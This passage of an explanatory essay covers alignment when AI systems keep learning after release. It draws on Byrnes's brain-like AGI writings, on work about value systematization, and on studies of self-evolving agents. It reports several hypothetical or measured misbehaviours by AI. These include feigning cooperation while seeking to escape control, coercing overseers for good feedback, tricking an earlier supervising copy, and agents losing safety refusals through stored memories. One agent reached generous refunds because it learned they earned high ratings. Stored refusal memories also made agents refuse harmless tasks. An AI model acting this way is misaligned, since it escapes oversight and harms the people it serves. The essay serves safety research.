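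Byrnes's system also has no separate training stage. A language model can reconcile two facts that seem to conflict by changing its weights during training, but after release it can do so only in its temporary activations. Byrnes's system would keep changing its weights after release, so developers would never have a finished version to test.

### How value reaches a concept that nobody specified

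Programmers can't make a new system value honesty, because it doesn't have the concept yet. Byrnes argues that people, too, can only like things they have a concept of. When a reader asked whether someone who loves cats already likes a breed she has never heard of, Byrnes replied that she neither likes nor dislikes it. She would like it if the thought occurred to her, but until then she can't make a plan to find one.

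Value therefore has to attach to concepts as they form. In *Valence & Normativity*, Byrnes argues that a thought is more likely to seem good if it involves a concept the thinker likes. A simplified value function could give every concept a weight and add up the weights of those that are active. After each step, it would compare its estimate with what happened, using the temporal-difference error:

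δ = *r* + γ*V*(next) − *V*(now)

Here *r* is the reward, *V*(now) is the estimate for the current situation, *V*(next) is the estimate for the next one, and γ sets how much the future counts. The weight of every active concept then changes by αδ, where α is the learning rate.

Suppose a full net earns the learner on the fishing boat a reward of 1. The learner has a concept of bait, with a weight of 0.6. It has just formed a concept of the sound that drives fish into the net, with a starting weight of 0. It uses both and fills the net. Ignoring future value, the error is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. With a learning rate of 0.5, both weights rise by 0.2, to 0.8 and 0.2. The sound now has some value, although no programmer knows about it. The table shows what happens if the learner sometimes uses the sound alone and the net is full every time.

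| Haul | Active concepts | Estimate | Error | Bait weight afterwards | Sound weight afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bait and sound | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 2 | Sound | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 3 | Bait and sound | 1.4 | −0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 4 | Sound | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 5 | Bait and sound | 1.3 | −0.3 | 0.45 | 0.55 |

If this continues, the sound's weight approaches 1 and the bait's approaches 0, because the sound predicts a full net by itself.

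The order of events also matters. If the bait's weight had already been 1 when the learner first used both the bait and the sound, the error would have been zero and the sound would have gained no weight. Byrnes calls this "finders keepers". It makes the flounder case harder to fix. A learner that already expects a penalty for injuring anything that moves by itself will make no error about a swimming cod, so more examples of cod won't attach the penalty to its new concept of fish until it has injured a flounder.

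Credit can also go to the wrong concept, because it goes to whatever thought is active when the reward arrives. Someone who unexpectedly wins a prize may credit her lucky underwear. A means can also become an end. Byrnes used to take out his phone because he wanted to check Twitter, and after enough repetitions he found himself taking it out without knowing why.

The system chooses plans by their learned value, which can differ from the reward they would bring. In *Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes gives the example of people who avoid an addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted, even though taking it would be rewarding. Some alcoholics take disulfiram, which makes drinking unpleasant, in effect editing their own reward function to match their values. Such editing is sensible for a person, but it would be alarming in a machine whose programmers were relying on the reward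 function to correct it. The reward function also corrects the system only after it has acted, which is too late if the plan was to copy itself onto the internet.

### New concepts and new options arrive together

Byrnes thinks open-ended progress requires generating ideas, selecting the good ones, and accumulating them so that later ideas can build on earlier ones. For example, mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper would come out knowing more mathematics. They wouldn't need new data or a proof assistant, because they can judge which ideas make sense.

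In 2025, Byrnes argued that publicly available models didn't do all of this to any significant degree, partly because they lost whatever they worked out after training once it left their context window. The Navier–Stokes proof shows that a model can now accomplish a great deal within a single project. But a computer can check a proof, and Byrnes is more concerned with systems that can make the same kind of progress in fields that lack such a check, such as economics or military strategy. He thinks there is some truth in the objection that people haven't made much progress in those fields either, but that it goes much too far.

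Each cycle can change both the system's ontology and its options. When the fishing system discovers the sound, it gains a new way to describe the sea and to catch fish. Its motives formed before it had either. They may have led it to choose well between kinds of bait, but that is weak evidence of how it will choose once it can also use the sound. Its next actions may lead to further discoveries, so its situation keeps getting less like the one in which developers tested it.

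To illustrate this, Byrnes imagines a designer called Ev, who created humans 100,000 years ago and wanted them to pass on their genes. She gave them hunger, a taste for sugar and a dislike of pain, checked that these drives worked in Africa at the time, and left. People today have much the same brains and drives, but they have invented ice cream, contraception and video games, and much of what they do would surprise her.

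It isn't even clear whether Ev would be pleased if people replaced their DNA with a molecule that didn't get cancer. She might never have thought about whether they would still be passing on their genes, just as the developers never decided whether their rule about fish covered whales.

The analogy is loose, because Ev wasn't watching and developers could be. But Byrnes doubts that watching is enough. He compares a well-meaning AI system to a new president who wants to stay honest. The president can give an accountant all the bank passwords and meet regularly with a sensible friend, but there is no reliable way to control what the president will want later. Byrnes thinks it may be a good idea for developers to keep an early copy of the system and let it veto some of the later version's decisions. But the later version might learn to trick the early copy, or it might have improved, in which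 case the early copy would hold it back.

### Whether alignment or capability generalizes further

Optimists argue that alignment generalizes further than capabilities, the opposite of Yudkowsky's claim, because people usually find it easier to know what they want than to know how to get it. For example, most people have no idea how to make a super-plague, but they are against making one. Optimists conclude that a system that has learned people's preferences could apply them to abilities that nobody has yet, and could ask when it wasn't sure.

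Byrnes agrees that a robust motive to be helpful would guide a system through many new situations, but he doubts the motive would stay robust while the system's ideas and options kept changing. He also argues that today's language models can't settle this, because they don't yet learn in the open-ended way he has in mind. That is reasonable, but it means he has no direct evidence for his side either.

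One reply is that concepts generalize better than raw sensations. The genome can specify only simple rewards, such as the one for sweetness that led people to ice cream. But thoughtful adults also have goals about concepts such as their children's welfare, and parents still care about it when their children move abroad and appear only on a screen. Developers might do much better than Ev if they could give a system goals of this kind. The reply is persuasive when the concept is stable. De Blanc's engineers also defined their goal using a concept, that of atoms, but it didn't carry over to quantum mechanics.

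People also keep some values through enormous changes. They still avoid injury, for instance, although the dangers now include car crashes. A commenter who made this point expects training to reinforce "don't kill humans" so strongly in almost all AI systems that it would survive too. It might, but injuries still hurt, so the human reward system keeps reinforcing people's avoidance of them. A rule against killing would be reinforced in the same way only if the machine's reward function kept detecting violations, including kinds its programmers hadn't imagined.

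Progress may also be gradual enough for developers to correct mistakes along the way. One commenter cited Toby Ord's estimate that the computation needed for pretraining grows as the 20th power of accuracy, so doubling accuracy would take about a million times as much computation. If each model is only slightly more capable than the last, safety methods that work on one will probably work on the next.

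Byrnes replied that autonomous learning is a different kind of progress. People went from stone tools to nuclear weapons without anyone giving them larger brains. He expects the transition to take longer than a single training run, perhaps a couple of years, but he thinks people will waste the time. He also accepts that this particular problem would disappear if overseers had basically the same concepts and abilities as the system at every step and kept realigning it. Gradual progress therefore helps only if people can keep up with the system's concepts, which he doubts.

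### Attaching value to a chosen concept

If goals about concepts last longer, developers could pick a concept themselves. Byrnes calls his version a "plan for mediocre alignment". Developers would wait until the world model had learned a concept such as human flourishing, get the system to think about it, and then assign a very high value to whatever was active. On the boat, they might do this with "healthy fish stocks" instead of hoping that rewards for good hauls would lead the system to value them.

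Developers would have difficulty selecting only the intended concept. The words "human flourishing" may also activate the system's concepts of the person who wrote them, or of how people describe flourishing in books, and the developers could end up attaching value to those concepts.

Even the right concept has unclear boundaries. Byrnes asks whether it is "helpful" to talk a religious fundamentalist out of believing in a false god. Doing so fits some of what people mean by the word but not the rest. As a system learns more, it encounters more such cases, and he has no good method for getting it to resolve them in ways people would endorse.

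Developers would also have to decide whether the value function should keep learning. If it does, the rewards may gradually replace the value they set by hand. *Reward Function Design* calls the extreme case "over-sculpting", in which the system's desires fit the reward function so closely that the system exploits every mistake in it. For example, if human feedback is part of the reward, the system might force people to give good feedback by kidnapping their families.

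The opposite problem is under-sculpting, where the value function stops learning too early and new concepts get no value of their own. On the boat, this might not be so bad. The sound would have a weight of 0, but if the system knew that the sound stopped fish from spawning, the thought of using it would include the thought of shrinking stocks, which would count against using it. This safeguard would depend on "healthy fish stocks" keeping its meaning. Byrnes thinks that stopping all updates to the value function at a fixed time is too crude. He is more hopeful about blocking certain updates in certain situations, but he doesn't have a full solution.

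The choice of concept matters as well. Byrnes sketched a paperclip maximiser that rates each plan on two concepts, "there will ultimately be lots of paperclips" and "the humans will remain in control". The second has to cover the whole plan, because if it were only "the humans will end up in control", the system could take control from people and return it much later. Byrnes suggests combining the two ratings with a weighted average or something more complicated, but a plain weighted average would let enough paperclips outweigh any loss of control.

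He claims only that the mediocre plan isn't certain to end in human extinction. The plan has to keep working no matter how much the AI learns, without people correcting it along the way, and there is no historical example of anyone fixing a learned concept as a permanent goal.

### Rewards that respond to thoughts

Byrnes's other main idea is a better reward function. He calls a reward function "behaviourist" if it depends only on the system's visible actions and the state of the world, as almost all existing ones do. Such a function can penalise a lie only when someone catches it. Suppose an undetected lie earns 1 and a detected lie earns −1. In the simple value function, the weights that predict both rewards exactly are 1 for lying and −2 for getting caught, so lying still has a positive value despite the penalty. Byrnes expects this to lead eventually to a system that acts cooperatively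 while looking for a chance to escape control.

He thinks human social instincts avoid this by responding to what a person is thinking. In *Reward Function Design*, he imagines an all-powerful being offering his spouse a small bubble tea if he presses a button that would destroy a planet of peaceful aliens. He wouldn't press it, even though nobody would ever find out. In his account, people get an unpleasant signal from believing that someone is suffering, even if that person is far away. They also get a small reward from imagining that people they admire would approve of them. He guesses this may happen 10,000 times a day.

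Byrnes uses the example of a spider to explain how a reward could respond to a belief. The genome can build a detector for a spider in view, but not for one that someone knows is hiding nearby. A hidden spider may seem bad at first because it resembles a visible one, but if it never produces a negative reward, the learner will come to ignore it. With a starting value of −1 and a learning rate of 0.5, the value falls to about −0.03 after five harmless encounters. Byrnes's solution is to put a learned predictor before the reward function. Because the thought of a hidden spider resembles the sight of one, the predictor triggers a real negative reward, so the fear lasts.

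Nobody knows how to write a reward function like this for a machine. Byrnes considers human social instincts one of the most important things for researchers to reverse-engineer, because they seem to prove that a suitable reward function exists. He has proposed parts of an explanation, but no usable code.

Invented concepts would be a problem here too. The predictor recognises hidden spiders because they share associations with visible ones. It could therefore miss a kind of harm that the system represents in an entirely new way, even if that representation is accurate and includes the system's role in causing the harm. Because the system constantly searches for highly rated thoughts, it may also find ways of thinking about a plan that avoid triggering the predictor, much as people avoid thinking about who made their cheap clothes.

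Human instincts aren't a very safe model either. The same desire for approval that discourages lying can lead someone to mock a stranger for wearing the wrong jeans. How a machine acted on that desire would depend heavily on whose approval it cared about. Byrnes also worries that charming AI companions could give people the rewards of friendship without another person.

### Whether an overseer has to understand the concepts

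Byrnes initially argued that if people tried to supply the rewards themselves by watching the system's thoughts, they wouldn't understand what they saw. The thoughts would be patterns of activity in an enormous world model and would include concepts the system had invented. He compared the task to using a record of the connections in Magnus Carlsen's brain to judge how well the chess champion was playing.

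A reader objected that the part of Carlsen's brain that supplies rewards doesn't understand chess either. In Byrnes's model, that part gets predictions about things it can recognise, such as pain or food. Overseers could likewise train the system to predict how each plan would affect things they understand, such as the future climate and everything else people need to stay alive. The reader admitted that a complete list of these things might be too hard to write.

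Byrnes agreed with the objection and revised the post in March 2026. The new version describes a possible scorecard that rates each thought on qualities such as honesty and rule-following. Byrnes sees no point in having a person grade the scorecard, because everyone already knows that honesty is good and a program could apply that judgement. A program could also keep up with the number of thoughts. A system at human speed might have ten a second, and Byrnes expects such systems to run 10 to 100 times faster, with millions of copies.

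The reader seems to be right that overseers don't always need to understand a new concept, because broad, familiar outcomes can cover many causes that nobody has thought of. As with the falling egg counts, a forecast of a poor catch would give the crew enough reason to object to the sound. They wouldn't have to put "spawning" on their list, because "next year's catch" would already be on it.

But the predictions also have to be accurate. The system learns to predict next year's catch from past catches, none of which followed a year of using the sound. If its prediction is wrong, it will find out only when the fish fail to return. Byrnes thinks making the scorecard reliable in a very powerful system is essentially the same problem as getting the value function to match the reward function, which he considers unsolved.

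Interpretability could be a useful check on the scorecard, but *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* warns against depending on it. Researchers might understand one entry in the world model after careful study, but there could be millions of entries, and the system would keep changing them. If developers paused the system for every new analysis, a less careful competitor could overtake them.

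In a separate exchange, a participant suggested asking the system what a proposed plan would lead to and letting people judge the answer. Byrnes replied that the system would have to decide which consequences to mention and which comparisons would make them clear, and that those decisions depend on values. He doubts that anyone is really in charge when people make the judgements but the system has the understanding. A fixed list of questions would give the system less choice about what to mention, but people would have to write the list before they knew which new concepts to ask about.

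## Language-model agents that keep learning after release

Language-model agents already keep learning after release, mostly by writing things down, though this is a weaker kind of learning than that of Byrnes's brain-like system, which nobody has built. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude summarise past conversations and put the summary in the context window of the next one. Coding agents load a file of instructions at the start of each session, and some can edit it. The weights never change, so deleting the text undoes the learning. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, an essay on how close AI is to learning in its weights, compares these agents to people who can't form new memories and depend on a diary.

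Other methods are still at the research stage. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that developers attach to a frozen model. Developers usually train adapters by fine-tuning, but Doc-to-LoRA uses a second network to generate an adapter directly from a document. Titans, a design from Google Research, has a memory network that changes its own weights in response to surprising input. A later design, Hope, has layers that update at different speeds. In one test, a model learned two rare languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other. With ordinary in-context learning, it forgot the first after learning the second, but with three levels of memory it kept nearly all of the first. The models in these experiments had at most 8 billion parameters.

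The essay states that no leading model could learn by updating its weights after release. In *Beyond Static Intelligence*, a talk at the AI Engineer World's Fair, Asawa (2026) still described the standard practice as training a model offline and releasing a frozen copy. One obstacle is cost, because companies serve many users at once with the same weights, which would be less efficient if every user's copy were different.

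Notes and weight updates may differ in whether they can give a model new concepts. According to the essay, in-context learning probably recombines representations the model already has, while weight updates could create new ones. This is consistent with Byrnes's argument about linear algebra, and neither claim has been tested. Notes can still change how an agent applies a concept. If the fishing agent writes "whales are mammals, so the fish rule doesn't cover them", it has split the category for every later session, even though its network represents whales as it did before.

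### Safety training is no longer the last change

In her keynote, *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, Stephanie Chan argues that much of AI evaluation and alignment will stop working once models change after release. She gives two main examples. Companies publish safety tests of each new model in a system card, but the card describes the model only as it was at release. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is a large and expensive part of training, so developers can't repeat it after every update. Chan asks her audience to imagine that every Fortune 500 company has its own model that updates every minute, which would produce 720,000 new versions a day.

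Little now changes a model after safety training, which gives that training what *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* calls a last-mover advantage. An agent that learns on the job effectively goes through another stage of training. This stage trains it to do the job well, using data that nobody has selected with safety in mind. The essay compares this to people who become less honest about how they spend their time when their employer rewards billable hours.

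The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes how a coding assistant that learns from its users' satisfaction could become less cautious. In its example, some users object when the assistant refuses a request, and many of them have a legitimate reason. The assistant therefore learns to refuse less often, although nobody has attacked it. The original test results then describe a more cautious model than the one in use.

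Removing dangerous knowledge before release also gives less protection when an agent keeps learning. Developers might filter virology out of the pretraining text or use gradient routing to remove it from the model, but neither helps much if the agent can later read about virology and remember it.

Evaluators can't easily recreate the agent they would need to test. It may act on months of memories in which one event led to another, and building up a similar history before release is probably impractical. Evaluators also can't ask about something that neither they nor the agent has discovered yet, such as a sound that stops fish from spawning.

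### Updates that people can read and undo

How much this matters depends on how legible and how bounded the updates are. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* calls an update legible if people can read what the agent has learned, and calls updates bounded if they can take the agent only so far from the version that developers tested.

When a fishing agent records what it learns in two pages of notes that the crew reads every week, its updates are legible and fairly bounded. If it decides that whales aren't fish, the crew will probably find the sentence and can delete it. An agent that changes its weights after every haul, without any limit, could make the same decision, but the crew would have no sentence to find and might have to discard months of learning to undo it. An adapter, which is a small set of added weights, falls in between because it is easy to remove but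 nobody can simply read it.

Readable notes have their own risks. As with written rules, the agent and the crew may mean different things by the same word. The essay also points out that an agent could reproduce its personality elsewhere by copying a few text files, without stealing any weights.

According to the essay, companies are somewhat unlikely to publicly release agents with unbounded, unreadable updates, though this is less certain if open-source agents of this kind perform much better. Companies may also want such agents internally for their hardest research problems, where notes might not be enough. If so, the agents most likely to form new concepts would also be the hardest to inspect.

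### When an agent simplifies its values

An agent that remembers its conclusions can also change its values by thinking about them. The AI researcher Richard Ngo calls this value systematization when the agent comes to see its earlier values as special cases of a simpler, broader one. His main example, which *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* discusses, is utilitarianism. Someone starts with ordinary moral intuitions, such as that cruelty and theft are wrong, and comes to care mainly about maximising welfare, which explains many of them. Like a good theory in physics, the simpler principle gives clear answers where the older rules were vague.

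Suppose the fishing agent has separate rules to release whales, keep away from nesting birds and kill fish quickly. It notices that all these rules reduce suffering, and adopts the goal of reducing suffering at sea. The new goal also protects seals, which nobody had mentioned, and this would probably please the crew. But because sharks make other fish suffer, the agent might also decide to kill the sharks, or to empty the bay of animals so that nothing in it can suffer.

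Researchers disagree about whether agents will reflect on their main goals. A developer might train an agent not to question its instructions. The essay argues that a good planner already has to ask whether a subgoal is worth pursuing, and could easily ask the same about its main goals when two of them conflict. Developers may also encourage this reflection. In its constitution for Claude, for example, Anthropic says it hopes the model will reflect on its values and endorse them. A chatbot's conclusions used to disappear when the conversation ended, but an agent with a memory can keep its conclusions, and agents with a shared memory can share them.

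A change of ontology can also start the process. The philosopher Derek Parfit concluded that being the same person over time consists only of psychological continuity. He inferred that it makes no sense to care greatly about one's own future welfare but not at all about other people's. Many people would consider this change in his values an improvement.

The essay's more worrying example is an agent that values conscious welfare and then becomes an eliminativist, concluding that consciousness doesn't exist. The agent could go on caring about whatever people ordinarily call consciousness, as philosophers who think consciousness is an illusion often do, and still try to prevent pain. It could instead transfer the value to something more basic in its new ontology, such as any system that represents some of its own states as bad. That might protect most of the same animals, but it might also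 protect some simple computer programs and leave out newborn babies. Finally, the agent could decide that its goal was never about anything real and that nothing matters.

The agent's new view of consciousness is the same in each case, so more evidence about consciousness wouldn't help it choose between them. The outcome depends on what the agent does with a value when the concept behind it fails. An agent that has systematized its values could lose more. If it has separate values against pain, lying and breaking promises, giving up the concept of consciousness might affect only the first, but if it has reduced all three to conscious welfare, it could lose them all at once.

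There are still good reasons to let agents systematize their values. An agent that never did so would have no principled way to settle conflicts between its rules, and would keep treating whales according to the category it started with. People have extended moral concern to animals partly by asking what their existing rules were for. The essay describes this kind of change as often desirable and even necessary, but very hard to predict. At worst, an agent might adopt an extreme form of negative utilitarianism and kill everyone to end suffering.

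Most of the danger seems to come from an agent acting on a new principle before anyone has examined it. If the fishing agent wrote down "reduce suffering" as a proposed summary of its rules, the crew could ask about sharks and reject it. This would work only if the crew could understand the agent's updates and the agent waited for an answer.

### Agents that changed through their own learning

Experiments have so far found simpler changes. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested agents before and after they improved themselves. One, a coding agent that used a 480-billion-parameter Qwen model, worked on a standard set of programming problems for three rounds and saved summaries of its strategies. It refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code at first, but only 54.4% with the summaries in its context window. The refusal rate rose to 66.9% when the researchers told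 the agent to treat the summaries as references and decide for itself.

Another agent handled simulated customer service for 100 rounds and was tested on ten questions every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much worse. Its logs showed that it had recently received a high rating after granting an unreasonable refund, and had concluded that refunds lead to high ratings. Ten questions is a small test, but the logs make it plausible that this conclusion caused the decline.

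Shao and colleagues also tested models that changed their own weights by inventing programming problems and learning to solve them. These models became less safe too, but gradually. To illustrate how small declines can add up, *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) calculates that an agent that loses 1% of its safety compliance in each generation would have lost about 40% after 50 generations, since 0.99⁵⁰ is about 0.61. The 1% rate is hypothetical, and the refund agent's decline wasn't smooth.

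Memories of harmless tasks can also make an agent less careful. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let agents collect experience only from harmless tasks, then gave them harmful requests. To test whether a longer prompt alone might have the same effect, they also replaced the memories with extra instructions of the same length. The table shows how often the agents carried out harmful requests in a web browser.

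| Model | No memories | With memories | Extra instructions instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

The increase for Claude is small enough to be due to chance, but the pattern is consistent. The extra instructions had little effect. Zhao and colleagues think the memories make agents more inclined to act because they describe how to complete tasks but not when to stop. For instance, a note on how to light a stove is harmless in ordinary use but becomes dangerous if someone asks the agent to start a fire. When the agents could also save memories of refusing harmful requests, they became safer but started to refuse harmless ones too.

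In *SEABench*, Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026) studied personal assistants that could rewrite their own instructions, memory procedures or tools. Each assistant first did ordinary tasks and learned from feedback. The researchers then switched off its learning and compared it with a copy that had never learned. In one case, an assistant had written itself a tool that removed private details only if the user asked. In other cases, assistants applied a rule that was useful for one task to every task.

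In the headline result, the assistants that had learned failed 316 of 720 safety tests, while the copies failed none. This greatly exaggerates the difference, because the researchers searched for cases where the learner failed and the copy didn't. Across all the tests they tried during the search, the learners failed 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32%) and the copies failed 833 (24%). The difference is still clear, though these tests also came from a search for failures. On the 720 selected tests, learning also raised the share of tasks completed from 36% to 47%, so developers have a reason to want it.

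These experiments show that an agent can become less safe through ordinary work, without an attacker, but none of them demonstrates an ontology shift. In most of them the weights were frozen, so the models presumably kept the same concepts and applied a habit or a rule too widely. The self-trained models could have formed new concepts, but Shao and colleagues measured their behaviour and not their internal activity.

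### Holding a model to its earlier behaviour

Most proposed remedies treat this as forgetting, the familiar tendency of neural networks to lose old skills as they learn new ones. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Models*, a survey of continual learning in language models, describe a general approach that adds a second term to the loss:

loss = current preference loss + λ · difference from earlier aligned behaviour

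(Their version can also include stored examples of past preferences.) A larger λ holds the model closer to its earlier behaviour. Suppose the fishing agent used to release whales only 20% of the time, and the crew now want it to release them every time. If both terms are squared differences and *p* is the new rate of release, the loss is

(1 − *p*)² + λ(*p* − 0.2)²

This is lowest at *p* = (1 + 0.2λ)/(1 + λ), which is 60% for λ = 1 and 40% for λ = 3. The second term preserves old behaviour, including old mistakes, and it can slow a correction that extends an old value to a new concept. Chen and colleagues distinguish forgetting a norm from having two conflicting norms, and report that most existing methods address only forgetting.

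*LifeAlign* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trained 7- and 8-billion-parameter models on six sets of preferences in turn, including harmlessness and truthfulness. The method mixes saved examples from each set into later training. It also gives more weight to pairs of answers that the model still gets wrong, by multiplying the usual loss by (1 − *q*)², where *q* is the probability the model gives the preferred answer. A pair with a *q* of 0.1 keeps 81% of its loss, and one with a *q* of 0.95 keeps 0.25%. Ordinary training on one set after another lowered a Qwen model's scores on the earlier sets by an average of 9.2 points, according to an AI judge. *LifeAlign* raised them by 1.3 points, but lowered a Mistral model's by 1.7.

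Much of the improvement came from a step that adjusts each update after training. It splits the change in the weights into a part along the directions of earlier alignment updates and a part perpendicular to them, then halves the first part. If the earlier direction is (1, 0), an update of (3, 4) becomes (1.5, 4), and an update of (−3, 4) becomes (−1.5, 4). The step therefore weakens updates that reinforce earlier training just as much as those that reverse it.

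In *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) remove the overlapping part completely. They first compute gradients on a few reference examples of behaviour they want to keep. A small change Δ to the weights changes the loss on an example by about *g* · Δ, where *g* is that example's gradient. If Δ is perpendicular to *g*, the product is zero and the old behaviour hardly changes. The gradients shift during training, so the method recalculates them at intervals.

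Sun and colleagues used this method to protect a model's general abilities from safety training. Protecting safety from later learning would require using examples of safe behaviour as the reference instead. The protection would cover only behaviour similar to those examples. If the examples include cod but no whales, an update that makes the agent harpoon whales may be perpendicular to all of them, so the method would not block it.

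The philosopher W. V. Quine described beliefs as a web in which experience easily changes those at the edge but rarely reaches the core, such as the laws of logic. In a keynote, Chan asks whether networks could similarly have a core of fundamental values that stays fixed while everything else can change. This might preserve the rule "do not harm fish", but it wouldn't protect whales, because "whales are fish" is an ordinary belief near the edge that could change.

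### Repeating the training and the tests

Developers could also end each day's training with safety training before redeploying the model. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* cites a 2026 proposal by Jackson and colleagues to do this with a small amount of character training, which teaches a model the traits its developers want it to have, such as honesty.

Repeating the same exercises mainly protects old behaviour. But unlike methods that hold a model to its past, daily training acts on the concepts the model has now, so it looks the most capable of these remedies at helping a model apply an old value to a new concept. If the agent has just separated whales from fish, new exercises about whales can attach the old value to the new category. Someone still has to notice the new category, decide whether the rule covers it and write the exercises.

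It is also unclear how much a short session of safety training can repair. When Shao and colleagues gave one of their self-trained models some extra safety training, its safety score rose only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level. They did this only once, after the model's safety had already declined, so daily sessions might work better.

Scheduled re-evaluation can only tell developers when to step in. It doesn't change the model, so it can't protect old behaviour or extend a value to a new concept. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests that test results should have an expiry date, and that a model which drifts too far from the tested version should be retested automatically. It acknowledges that nobody has fully developed these ideas. If an agent really did lose 1% of its compliance per generation, and developers could accept a loss of 5%, its results would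 expire after about five generations. A fixed schedule works less well for sudden changes like the refund agent's, which could do harm for several rounds before the next test.

Frequent testing is expensive, and Chan warns that a model that keeps learning may also adapt to the tests, particularly if they feed into its training. In her slides, she suggests checking for consistency instead of fixed answers. A self-driving car, for example, should follow traffic laws in the same way by day and by night, even after the laws change. Testers could likewise check whether the fishing agent treats a whale the same way when it is labeled a "large fish" in a report. This check can reveal a rule that depends on a label, but an agent that harpoons the whale under either description would pass.

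Testers therefore need new questions as well as new tests. If an agent keeps what it learns in notes, testers can read an entry about whales breathing air and get a good idea of what to ask next. If it learns by updating its weights, they have to think of asking about whales themselves or find the new concept inside the network.
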